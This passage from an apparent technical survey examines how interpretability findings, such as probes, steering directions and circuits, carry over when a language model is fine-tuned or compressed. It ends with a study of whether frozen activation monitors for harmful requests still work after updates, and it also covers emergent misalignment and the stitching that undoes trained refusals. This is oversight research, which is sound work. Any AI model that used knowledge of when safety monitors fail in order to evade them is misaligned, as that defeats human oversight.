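| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the model's judgments of news and textbook texts but made its judgments of chats worse than chance. Probes applied at the positions of the text still transferred between the base and fine-tuned versions with almost no loss. The simplest explanation is that training taught the model to rely on cues that work for news but are misleading for chats.

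This explanation can be tested text by text. Laubrock trained a probe for news authorship on the base model and applied it to the chats. The probe's scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, and at 0.04 with those of models trained on random labels. Classifiers trained on words or letter sequences from the same news articles correlated less strongly (0.32 and 0.43) and added little to the probe's predictions. A probe on the old version could therefore predict many of the new version's errors on individual texts, which is strong evidence that fine-tuning had connected the answer to cues the base model already represented.

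For the newspaper segments, the random labels barely changed the answers, yet they produced a transfer deficit of 0.86 d′ at the last position (the answer position), compared with 0.22 without any added judgments. A large change at that position is therefore not enough to conclude that the judgment has changed.

However, the experiment doesn't explain the original decline, because training on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the effect of OLMo 2's official fine-tuning, which used about 940,000 conversations and updated all the weights.

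### Steering one version with the other's direction

Researchers can also take a direction from one version and use it to steer the other. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) did this for backtracking, in which a reasoning model interrupts itself with "Wait" and tries another approach. The paper compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning that base model on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model.

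The researchers ran both models on the same reasoning texts. For each model, they averaged the activations about 8 to 13 tokens before a backtracking step and subtracted the average activation across the texts. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either direction to the reasoning model's activations at layer 10 made it backtrack more. Neither direction made the base model backtrack at any strength they tried.

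The same direction therefore has different effects in the two versions, which comparing directions alone would miss. When the researchers projected the base model's direction onto the output vocabulary, it had no significant positive effect on the word "Wait", so it did not work simply by making that word more likely. Directions for other steps of reasoning had much less effect. Random noise increased the number of "Waits" somewhat, so experiments like this need a noise control.

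Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed a representation the base model already had. That is plausible, but the direction is only part of the mechanism. It was active through much of the text, and backtracking sometimes occurred without it. It is also unclear what the direction represents in the base model, and the study covers only one pair of models.

Steering can also give the opposite result. Kassem and colleagues found that features from their fine-tuned models also steered the original models. The original models could therefore already respond to these features before fine-tuning made them active. In Ward's pair, the direction was already available in the original model, but only the fine-tuned model responded to it. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to steer both versions with directions from each.

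Where a model is steered also matters. Laubrock steered models at the last position, just before the answer, along the difference between the average activations for AI and human texts. Across 25 tests, the effect of steering correlated at 0.91 with the difference already visible in the unsteered answers. This kind of steering mostly repeats what the answers have shown when it is applied just before them. Steering at an earlier layer or at the positions of the text would give more independent evidence.

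### Reasoning training and existing mechanisms

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the effect of reasoning training by steering base models. For each of nine pairs of base and reasoning models, they sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking an intermediate result. They then trained one steering direction in the base model for each kind of step.

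The two models run side by side. If they predict the same next word, the base model writes it. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine which kind of step is due, and the hybrid steers the base model in the corresponding direction. The researchers measured how much of the difference in accuracy this recovered:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids recovered about 76 per cent for four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers. The paper gives 11 per cent for models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. In its table, the four models trained only by imitation average about 8 per cent, and adding a fifth, trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, raises the average to 11.

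The fairest comparison is between the two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, because both were trained from Qwen2.5-32B. The base model solved 69.5 per cent of school mathematics problems. The hybrid for the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 95.5 per cent, close to the 97.2 per cent solved by that reasoning model itself. The hybrid for the imitation-trained model solved only 78.4 per cent.

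Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while imitation changes the mechanisms themselves. Their control experiments support part of this, showing that both the directions and the choice of when to apply them matter. For two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the complete procedure recovered about 77 per cent. Choosing the kind of step at random lowered that to 20 to 28 per cent, and using random directions of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model.

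But the base model could not have reached these scores alone. The reasoning model marks every point where it would have written something different, and the researchers trained the steering directions to reproduce its choices there. The low recovery after imitation may also have other explanations. Imitation may move a model further from its base, which would make any reconstruction harder, and the researchers acknowledge that better steering directions might recover more.

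The nine pairs included the one that Ward and colleagues studied, and its hybrid recovered essentially nothing. This is compatible with their finding that Llama's base model already contained a direction related to backtracking, because fine-tuning seems to have built the mechanism that responds to that direction. For this pair, it would be wrong to say that fine-tuning only taught the base model when to use an ability it already had.

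### Returning to old behaviour with old activations

In the opposite experiment, researchers put the base model's activations into its fine-tuned successor. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) replaced the fine-tuned model's activations after one layer at every position, including each new word of the response, and left the layers above unchanged. They use the term "representational inertia" for cases where the fine-tuned model then behaves like the base model.

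One test used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been fine-tuned on bad medical advice and had started to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Inserting the original model's activations at layer 20 reduced the rate of these misaligned answers from 35.6 per cent to 5.0 per cent. The model's medical advice also improved, but its score of 58.3 was still well below the original model's 81.9.

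As a control, the researchers used a smaller Qwen model with the same kind of training. Its misalignment rate stayed between 23 and 39 per cent, close to the original 35, when they added either noise as large as the difference between the two versions' activations or a randomly rotated copy of that difference. The size of the disturbance therefore doesn't explain the effect. Stitching also reversed trained refusals and other alignment behaviours to varying degrees in released models. However, in one model that the researchers fully fine-tuned themselves, refusals persisted at every layer in all five runs.

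Inertia is informative only at intermediate layers. Near the top of the network, the base model has already done almost all the computation, so we would expect the output to resemble its own. Even at intermediate layers, the base model helps to produce every new word. When Sharma and Trivedi replaced only the activations for the prompt and let the fine-tuned model write the response, the effect was often weaker. In the smaller Qwen model, misalignment returned when they did this in the deeper layers.

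### What hybrids of two versions cannot prove

If inserting old activations at layer 10 removes a behaviour, that doesn't show that fine-tuning installed it in the first ten layers, because the layers above may also be necessary. Sharma and Trivedi tested this by reversing the stitch, with fine-tuned layers below and base layers above. For refusal, the two directions roughly agreed. For emergent misalignment, base activations removed the behaviour by layers 10 to 17, but the base model acquired it only when most of its layers came from the fine-tuned version. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, never reached the fine-tuned level in two of the models when base layers remained on top.

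The donor may also supply the answer itself, so a hybrid's higher accuracy does not show that the receiving model kept the knowledge. In another experiment, Sharma and Trivedi used a model that developers had trained to forget material from one field. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from about 31 per cent to 63 per cent when they inserted the original model's activations at layer 6. The researchers then gave the original model the same questions with the options in a different order. The hybrid chose the letter that was correct in the donor's version 61 per cent of the time and the letter that was correct in its own version only 13 per cent of the time, which showed that the inserted activations had carried the answer. Some of the knowledge probably had survived, because a separate test that used only a direction computed from the model after its training to forget recovered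 part of the lost accuracy.

A failed hybrid is even harder to interpret, because the recipient may lack the mechanism or may have it in different coordinates. For a version retrained from scratch, researchers would first need to fit a map between the two sets of activations, and the hybrid's success would depend partly on what that map had learned.

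## Tracing which parts of the network feed a judgment in each version

An update can move the computation behind a judgment to different components without changing the judgment or the weight of each concept in it. Anyone who monitors or edits particular components needs to know about such a move. Researchers look for it by extracting a circuit for the judgment from each version and comparing the two. The main difficulty is that two circuits extracted from the same version also differ.

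### Extracting a circuit

Circuit discovery treats a transformer as a graph. The nodes are its MLP blocks and its attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer. An edge connects one node to a later node that reads the first node's output from the residual stream. Even a small language model like Pythia-1.4B has 80,581 edges, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026).

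To measure how much an edge matters, researchers use pairs of prompts, such as a clean prompt "12 + 7 =" and a corrupted one "12 − 7 =". They run the model on the clean prompt but replace the edge's value with its value from the corrupted prompt. If the output changes a lot, the edge is important for the task. An exact test takes two runs per edge per prompt, or about 161 million runs for Pythia-1.4B with 1,000 prompts.

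Most studies therefore estimate the effects from gradients. A common method is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which scores all the edges with a few passes per prompt. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, write the score as

score(edge) = | (e(corrupted) − e(clean)) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇L(eₖ) |.

Here e(clean) and e(corrupted) are the activations on the two prompts, L is the loss, and the eₖ are m points on the way from one activation to the other. Wang and colleagues use m = 5.

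Averaging the gradient over several points matters when the output has levelled off. Suppose the output equals a signal x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger values. The clean prompt gives x = 2 and the corrupted one gives x = 0, so the true effect is 1. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, so a method that used only that point would give the edge a score of zero. At the five points 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and multiplying by the difference of 2 gives 0.8, which is much closer to the true effect.

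The researchers then keep the highest-scoring edges, 5 per cent of them in Wang's study, and check that these edges reproduce what the model does. If F(M) is the performance of the full model and F(C) that of the circuit alone,

faithfulness = (1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / F(M)) × 100%.

A circuit can be faithful to a model that is bad at the task, because faithfulness is measured against the model's own performance rather than the right answers.

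Faithfulness also depends on how strictly the researcher isolates the circuit. The strict test keeps only the selected edges, while a looser one keeps every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one selected edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the looser test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Faithfulness also varies with the extraction method. On a copying task, in models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2 to 15 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99 per cent. ACDC is a slower algorithm that removes edges one at a time and measures the effect.

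Unlike frozen probes, these scores don't depend on the coordinates. If an update rotates the residual stream and the network follows, the difference between the activations and the gradient both rotate by Q, and

(Qa) · (Qg) = a · g.

Researchers can compare the circuits of two versions without realignment, but only if the components correspond. If an update swapped two attention heads in one layer, the outputs would stay the same, but the circuit would appear to have changed. Fine-tuning normally leaves the heads where they were, but after retraining from scratch there is no reason to expect head 4 to do what it did before.

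### How much two circuits from the same version differ

The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard overlap, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly extracted EAP-IG circuits from GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The three tasks were choosing the right verb form, completing a date with a later year, and working out who receives something in a short story. The table gives the average overlaps and an invented figure for two versions.

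| What differed between the extractions | Edge overlap | Edges in common, for two circuits of 100 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset | 0.56 | 72 |
| A new dataset of the same kind | 0.79 | 88 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 89 |
| The version of the model (invented) | 0.45 | 62 |

An overlap of 0.45 means that 38 of every 100 edges are different, but resampling the prompts changes 28 even without a model update. The resampled overlaps also vary widely, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.19, so 0.45 would not be unusual within a single version. It would be strong evidence of a change against the baseline from new datasets, where the standard deviation is about 0.10.

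Resampling is the harsher test. A resample has as many prompts as the original dataset but draws them with replacement, so it repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37 per cent of the original ones. It therefore contains less information than a full new dataset. The right baseline is the one that matches how the researcher compares the versions:

1. Draw many resamples of the prompts, or collect several datasets, and extract a circuit from each version on each of them with the same settings.
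2. Compute the overlap between pairs of circuits from the old version, between pairs from the new version, and between one circuit from each.
3. Treat the update as having changed the circuit only if the overlap between versions is clearly below both of the others.

The two circuits in every pair should come from different prompts. If the two versions' circuits come from the same prompts, they share some of the sampling noise, which raises their overlap and can hide a real change.

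Much of the noise comes from variation among the prompts. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of each edge on each prompt and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. Their own circuits were, on average, well below that threshold.

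Settings can affect the resulting circuit even more than data. For the story task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one configuration gave a circuit whose overlap with the most typical circuit was only 0.07. But these circuits described the model poorly. They had 3 to 12 edges, and their answers differed from the full model's on 69 to 82 per cent of the prompts.

### Removing the unstable edges

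A researcher can drop the edges that cause the noise instead of measuring it and allowing for it. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) delete each prompt at random with probability p, extract a circuit from the remaining prompts, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep an edge if it appears in more than a share τ of the circuits and exclude it if it is absent from more than a share τ. They make no decision about the other edges, which they also leave out of the final circuit.

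The decisions come with a guarantee. With high confidence, they stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r prompts, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single prompt. Deleting 99 per cent of the prompts each time raises r to 59, but the dataset must then be large enough for the remaining 1 per cent to yield a sensible circuit.

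In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had 38 to 75 per cent fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits, depending on the task, and both kinds reached 100 per cent accuracy. Many edges in an ordinary circuit are therefore unnecessary, and including them when comparing versions will show unimportant differences.

The guarantee covers changes to the prompts, not to the weights, so a circuit certified in the old version may not hold in the new one. But a researcher could certify both versions on the same dataset and count an edge as changed only if it is certainly in one circuit and certainly out of the other. Small changes to the dataset couldn't explain those differences. Edges left undecided in either version would count as unknown.

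### Different circuits that do the same thing

Even a difference well beyond the noise may have no effect on how the model works. Networks often have several routes that can each carry a signal, and an algorithm that searches for a small circuit has to select among them. A slight change in the input can change which route it selects.

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task and the model fixed and changed only how common the words were. The models had to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. The researchers used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using words from four frequency bands and a mixed control set. Circuits for different bands had different edges, but when the researchers ran each circuit on every band, the edges that seemed specific to one band also helped on the others. The different edges therefore did not necessarily mean that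 the model processed rare and common words separately. In the four larger models, the edges common to most bands alone recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

To check that their methods could detect a difference if one existed, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed in six of them that the rules used different groups of components. In those models, both the comparison of edges and the test of function detected the difference. In the Pythia models, the smallest advantage on a circuit's own band that the test of function could reliably detect was about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller specialisations.

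To apply the same test between versions, the researcher runs the new version, keeping the old circuit's edges intact and giving every other edge its value from the corrupted prompt. If the old edges do about as well as the new version's own circuit, they are still sufficient, even if the two circuits share few edges. What those edges carry may still have changed, because an attention head can pass on several concepts at once, and an update could change their proportions without changing which edges matter.

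### Fine-tuning on arithmetic

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematical problem and extracted a circuit before training and at each of ten checkpoints. They mostly used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Accuracy rose a great deal, in one configuration from 18.3 to 80.5 per cent on adding and subtracting numbers up to 300. On nearly all tasks the circuits were over 70 per cent faithful throughout, and usually over 80, even before training, when the model got most answers wrong.

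To measure change, the researchers counted the nodes or edges that entered or left the circuit between neighbouring checkpoints, divided by the number in the initial circuit, and averaged over the n steps:

change rate = (1/n) Σₜ (number changed from t to t + 1) / (number at the start) × 100%

On three of the tasks, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Edges also changed at a higher rate than nodes on the other tasks, in two larger models, with other fine-tuning methods, and when all the weights were trained. Most of the changed edges were in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing components.

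The ratio is weak evidence for this, because a node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. If noise replaced 30 of the 100 edges at random in a circuit of ten nodes with ten edges each, 30 edges would leave and 30 would enter, so the edge rate would be 60 per cent, but almost certainly no node would lose all ten. Edges would therefore seem to change more than nodes even between two circuits from the same version. The formula also counts an edge twice if it drops out at one checkpoint and returns at the next, as edges close to the 5 per cent cut-off easily could.

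Wang and colleagues checked for stability within a version by altering part of the data and extracting the circuit again. These circuits were much more alike in the pre-trained and fine-tuned models than in a randomly initialised one. But a random model is a weak comparison, and the study doesn't compare this variation with the changes between checkpoints. Some of the change between checkpoints is probably real, since it shrank as accuracy levelled off, which a constant amount of noise would not explain. The claim that edges changed two to three times as much as nodes can't be read as a measure of rewiring. Running the fine-tuned model with the original circuit's edges would have been a more direct test.

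Prakash and colleagues reached a different conclusion in an earlier study, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). They looked at how models keep track of which object is where, and found that fine-tuning strengthened the existing circuit and added some components to it. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of tasks. Earlier studies used tasks the models could already do, such as one on which GPT-2 was about 98 per cent accurate, so they required little new circuitry. If Wang and colleagues are right, someone with a finding about a skill the old version had mastered could expect the skill's circuit to survive.

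### Whether mastered tasks keep their circuits

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested this more directly. They used 15 datasets in all, five of them as the main tasks, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B while also training them to preserve their performance on general science questions. Their measure, circuit distance, needs no cut-off between edges that are in the circuit and edges that are out. Let I(edge) be the size of the change in output when the researcher patches that edge. Then

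circuit distance = Σ over edges | I(edge, old version) − I(edge, new version) |,

with a correction for how large the effects are on each task.

For three tasks that Mistral already did fairly well, they selected 500 examples it answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. They compared these with three tasks on which its accuracy started below 40 per cent. The last column of the table, which comes from a separate measurement, gives the rank correlation between edge effects computed on two random fifths of the data in the same version, for attention only.

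| Task | Attention distance (× 10⁻⁵) | MLP distance (× 10⁻⁵) | Agreement within a version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun gender, 100% at the start | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Film-review sentiment, 100% at the start | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Resolving ambiguous references, 100% at the start | 1.06 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Boolean logic, below 40% | 1.35 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| Arithmetic, below 40% | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
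| Grammatical agreement, below 40% | 1.89 | 0.98 | 0.53 |

Attention circuits for the mastered examples moved about 60 per cent as far, on average, as those for the unmastered tasks. For MLPs the figure was nearly 90 per cent. This partly supports Wang's explanation, because mastery was associated with less movement in attention, but the circuits of mastered tasks still moved considerably. Chen and colleagues conclude that circuits migrate even when the model has nothing left to learn. However, the model's behaviour also changed slightly. Accuracy on the selected examples started at 100 per cent, so it could not rise, and it fell by between 2.7 and 6.9 percentage points.

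A larger problem is that two measurements of the same version would also give a positive circuit distance, because the distance adds up absolute differences and errors in the measured effects never cancel. Chen and colleagues don't report how large that distance is. The last column suggests it could be considerable, because the three tasks with the least agreement within a version also have the three largest attention distances. Some of the apparent migration, and some of the gap between mastered and unmastered tasks, may therefore be measurement noise. Computing the distance between the two random fifths would show how much.

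The study's other main result, that attention circuits move more than MLP circuits, has the same weakness, since attention effects also agreed less within a version. The attention distance may also be larger because it is a sum over edges, and the study counts many attention matrices in each layer but only two MLP matrices. Chen and colleagues describe no correction for this. The result did not hold for pronoun gender, where the MLP distance was larger.

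Comparisons between tasks within the same part of the network are easier to interpret. MLP distances were 0.84 and 0.74 for two pattern-based skills, copying and reversing a list, but 0.46 and 0.41 for two sets of factual questions. This fits the idea that circuits for factual knowledge are more likely to survive an update, but the evidence is limited to four datasets and one model.

### Using an old circuit to choose what to train

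Whether circuits move matters for several methods of editing a model or making it forget dangerous knowledge. These methods first locate the components that carry out a task and then train only those, on the assumption that the same components will carry out the task in the next version.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on arithmetic by training either all the weights, only the 800 components in the task's circuit, or 800 components chosen at random. Training the circuit worked better than training all the weights, but no better than training the random components. When they varied the number of components from 500 to 4,000, accuracy stayed between 0.71 and 0.76 for both circuit and random components.

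Their explanation is that freezing everything outside the old circuit also freezes components the new version would have come to rely on. The result fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that almost any 800 components are enough to learn the task, but a further experiment favours theirs. They fine-tuned the model freely, extracted the circuit from the result, and then trained only that circuit's components in the original model. Accuracy on arithmetic and on the science questions was clearly higher than when they had trained only the old circuit.

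Wang and colleagues found something similar when they gave extra trainable weights to the five layers whose edges had changed most during an earlier round of fine-tuning. Accuracy on adding and subtracting numbers up to 300 was 82.7 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent when the five layers were chosen at random. In both studies, the useful information came from a version that had already been updated, so someone with only the old version could not obtain it.

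Researchers have reported large benefits from locating knowledge in a model before removing it. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because facts depend mostly on MLPs, whose circuits move less. In their test, locating helped slightly when the model had to forget facts about biology (a forgetting score of 0.736, against 0.716 for random components) and made no real difference when it had to forget how to copy a sequence (0.955 against 0.952). These results fit their explanation, but the gap on biology is too small to support it strongly.

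### Attribution graphs

A circuit made of heads and MLP blocks shows where a signal travels but not which concepts it carries. In the invented chatbot, one MLP block might send the refusal decision information about both alarming words and intent to harm. If an update made the decision depend much less on one concept and much more on the other, the circuit could still have the same edges.

In an attribution graph, the nodes are features that are active on a particular prompt, along with the input words and the possible outputs. Each kind of edge describes a different relation:

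- An edge from an input word to a feature shows how strongly the word itself activates the concept.
- An edge from one feature to a later one shows whether the presence of one concept strengthens or weakens the other.
- An edge from a feature to an output shows how far the concept pushes the model towards that answer.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, gives the calculation for features at neighbouring layers. Let dᵢ be the direction of the earlier feature, let eⱼ be the vector the later SAE uses to score its feature, and let J describe how a small change at the earlier layer alters the activation at the later one. The weight of the edge is

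Wⱼᵢ = eⱼ · J dᵢ,

and multiplying it by the earlier feature's strength gives the estimated contribution on that prompt.

An edge's weight depends on both how the later layer reads its input and how the concepts are arranged. In the chatbot, the edge from "intent to harm" to "refusal" rose from 0.1 to 0.62 when an update tilted "intent to harm" towards alarming words, and from 0.1 to 0.8 when an update changed only the readout weights. A stronger edge is therefore a sign of either form of relational drift, and the researcher also has to compare the concepts' directions to tell which form occurred.

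Attribution graphs have their own source of noise. Small changes in score can alter which features a TopK SAE keeps, but the ordinary graph treats the selection as fixed after an intervention, so it misses every newly selected feature. Li tested this assumption on five public pairs of TopK SAEs for Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters. Removing a single feature changed the selection at the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for an average of 73 to 84 per cent of the total change, measured by squared length.

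Predicting the new scores and then selecting features again removes most of this error. On the main pair, the median error fell from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change would score 1. But the corrected graph was worse at predicting how the model's choice of verb form would change. The features that entered and left the graph implied a larger change in activations than occurred in the model. Much of the instability therefore comes from the dictionary rather than the network.

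An update to the weights also shifts the scores, so edges can appear or vanish between versions only because a feature has crossed the cut-off. Li saw a related effect between SAEs trained with different random seeds. When a graph was carried from one SAE to another, much of it was lost, and the lost part belonged to features just below the new SAE's cut-off. It is therefore worth checking whether a concept's feature narrowly missed selection before concluding that the concept no longer feeds a judgment. Using an SAE that doesn't select a fixed number of features also helps. In one that keeps every positive score, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5 per cent of the change.

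### Graphing only the difference between two versions

Building a separate graph for each version doubles the noise, and most of the two graphs will describe computation that the update didn't touch. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, build one graph of the difference. At each layer they keep the old version's MLP and train a small sparse dictionary, the adapter, to supply whatever the new version's MLP does differently:

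new MLP(x) ≈ old MLP(x) + T(x), where T(x) = D × ReLU(Ex + b) + c.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so each row of E detects one feature of the input, and the matching column of D is what that feature adds to the output. Attention and all other parts come from the new version, so every adapter feature represents some change in an MLP.

They trained adapters for two pairs of models. Their detailed analysis covers Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the Qwen model to reason at length. When the researchers put the old MLPs back into the new version, the resulting hybrid's most likely next word differed from the new version's 28.5 per cent of the time. Adding an adapter with only ten active features per word cut this to 9.2 per cent. Dictionaries that imitate a whole MLP typically need 20 to 200 active features per word.

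A language model classified only about 9 per cent of the adapter features as obviously connected with reasoning behaviour, about 37 per cent as responding to technical content and 48 per cent as responding to ordinary language. Some of these features may not reflect substantive changes because, as Hu and colleagues point out, a feature can also appear when the MLP now writes the same output in a slightly rotated or rescaled direction.

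Hu and colleagues used the adapter to find out why the new version so often interrupts itself with "Wait". In one example, the model had correctly found two numbers, 21 and 49, and their sum, 70, but its most likely next word was "Wait". In the attribution graph, adapter features that promote words of hesitation contributed most to this prediction. These depended on features that respond to the formatting around the user's message, and otherwise mostly on representations the old version already had. No adapter feature seemed to check the answer, and the "70" itself contributed almost nothing. The researchers infer that the changes to the MLPs trigger hesitation by reflex, though the old MLPs may still do some checking.

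They then identified all 5,623 features of these two kinds, about 2.5 per cent of the adapter, and tested them by removing and adding them.

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Hybrid with the full adapter | 5.5 |
| Full adapter without the 5,623 features | 0.5 |
| Hybrid with only the formatting features | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with only the hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both | 5.5 |

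Removing the features also roughly halved the length of the responses. Accuracy was unchanged on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26 to 20 per cent on the hardest. Changing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect. Suppressing the features in the real new version also shortened its responses and reduced accuracy somewhat more.

This is much better evidence of a changed route than a low overlap between two circuits. It doesn't depend on matching two noisy graphs, the adapter has no fixed number of features that would impose a cut-off, and the interventions have a random control. It also adds to the work of Ward and colleagues on a Llama model, where the base version already had a direction related to backtracking but steering along it had no effect. In the Qwen pair, the adapter adds the link from existing representations to the word "Wait".

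The adapter can't show what changed in attention, because the hybrid takes its attention from the new version. The hybrid showed little sign of long reasoning, so changes to attention aren't sufficient for this behaviour, but they may be necessary. Like patching between versions, the approach also depends on the two versions sharing coordinates. If they didn't, the old MLPs would process their inputs incorrectly, and the adapter would have to correct all the resulting errors.

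### Circuits shared by separately trained models

Two models that don't share coordinates need a common dictionary. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (ICML 2026), Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues train one across the layers of two large vision models at once. For each class of image, such as "rabbit", they extract a circuit of features from each model and compare the two. The circuits typically shared a few hundred features, which alone gave 89 to 98 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. The researchers could also transfer a class from one model to the other without further training the receiving model.

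Noise in the extraction is unlikely to have produced this result, because the result depends on what the common features can do in each model, not on how many edges match. The paper's other finding is closer to relational drift but less certain. For each pair of models, hundreds of features existed in both but belonged to only one model's circuit. The researchers attribute this to the models giving different weight to the same concepts. But features near the pruning cutoff could end up in only one circuit by chance, so the number needs a baseline from repeated extractions in a single model. The pairs are also different vision models, and successive versions of one language model may have more or less in common.

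## Reusing probes after fine-tuning or compression

A probe takes almost no compute to run, so developers can use one as an alarm that flags a request when the probe's score passes a threshold. After a model update, they can keep the old probe, train a new one on labelled examples, or convert the new version's activations so that the old probe fits them. Keeping the old probe is usually safe after compression but often unsafe after fine-tuning. The alarm can then fail badly even when the standard measure of the probe's accuracy hardly changes.

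### Frozen probes after twelve updates

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B and applied them unchanged after twelve updates. Five were compression methods. Three added a LoRA adapter trained on general instructions, safe behaviour or removing personal information from text, and three more merged those adapters into the weights. The last used QLoRA to train a safety adapter on a model already compressed to 4 bits.

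The probes detected harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and the unsafe requests in XSTest. XSTest contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Duan trained each probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt, at six layers and with five random subsets of the training data. Three compression methods were unavailable for Gemma, which left 2,520 combinations of model, concept, update, layer and subset.

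For each combination, Duan measured AUC on the same prompts before and after the update. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Before the full run, Duan decided to count a fall of 0.05 as a large drop and an AUC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit compression (bitsandbytes) | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
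| Compression of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Compression of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The gap between compression and fine-tuning is too large to be explained by the choice of criteria. When the threshold for a large drop was set anywhere from 0.03 to 0.07, compression stayed below 7 per cent and every kind of fine-tuning stayed above 35 per cent.

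The exact percentages are less certain, because the 1,680 fine-tuning results come from only a few trained adapters. Merging an adapter changed almost nothing, so the LoRA and merged rows are almost the same experiment. The QLoRA row covers only a safety adapter, while the LoRA row averages three kinds of adapter, so the table doesn't establish that QLoRA does more damage than LoRA with the same training data.

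The result for compression doesn't extend to QuaRot and similar methods, because none of the five that Duan tested rotates the residual stream.

How much the probes lost depended as much on the concept as on the update. The last column of the next table gives the approximate share of their separation that the probes lost. Separation is measured by d′, as in Laubrock, and calculated here from the median AUCs.

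| Concept | Median AUC before | Median change | Large drops | Failures | Separation lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% | 31% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% | 12% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% | 12% |
| Unsafe requests in XSTest | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% | 8% |

These rates combine all twelve updates. Compression caused only 16 of the 768 large drops, so the rate after fine-tuning alone must be at least 82 per cent for personal information and at most 12 per cent for XSTest.

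Part of the contrast between concepts comes from AUC itself, which changes little near 1 even when separation shrinks. A probe that starts at an AUC of 0.993 has to lose about 35 per cent of its separation before its AUC falls by 0.05, compared with only 19 per cent for one that starts at 0.848. Measured by separation, the probes for personal information were clearly the most fragile, and the other three were fairly similar.

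Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow detail of the text and may lie along directions with little variance, which fine-tuning can easily disturb. Training on the same subject is probably not the main reason for their losses, because in a later test the probes for personal information lost 0.13 to 0.15 under all three updates, not only the one aimed at personal information.

### Why a rotated direction can still work

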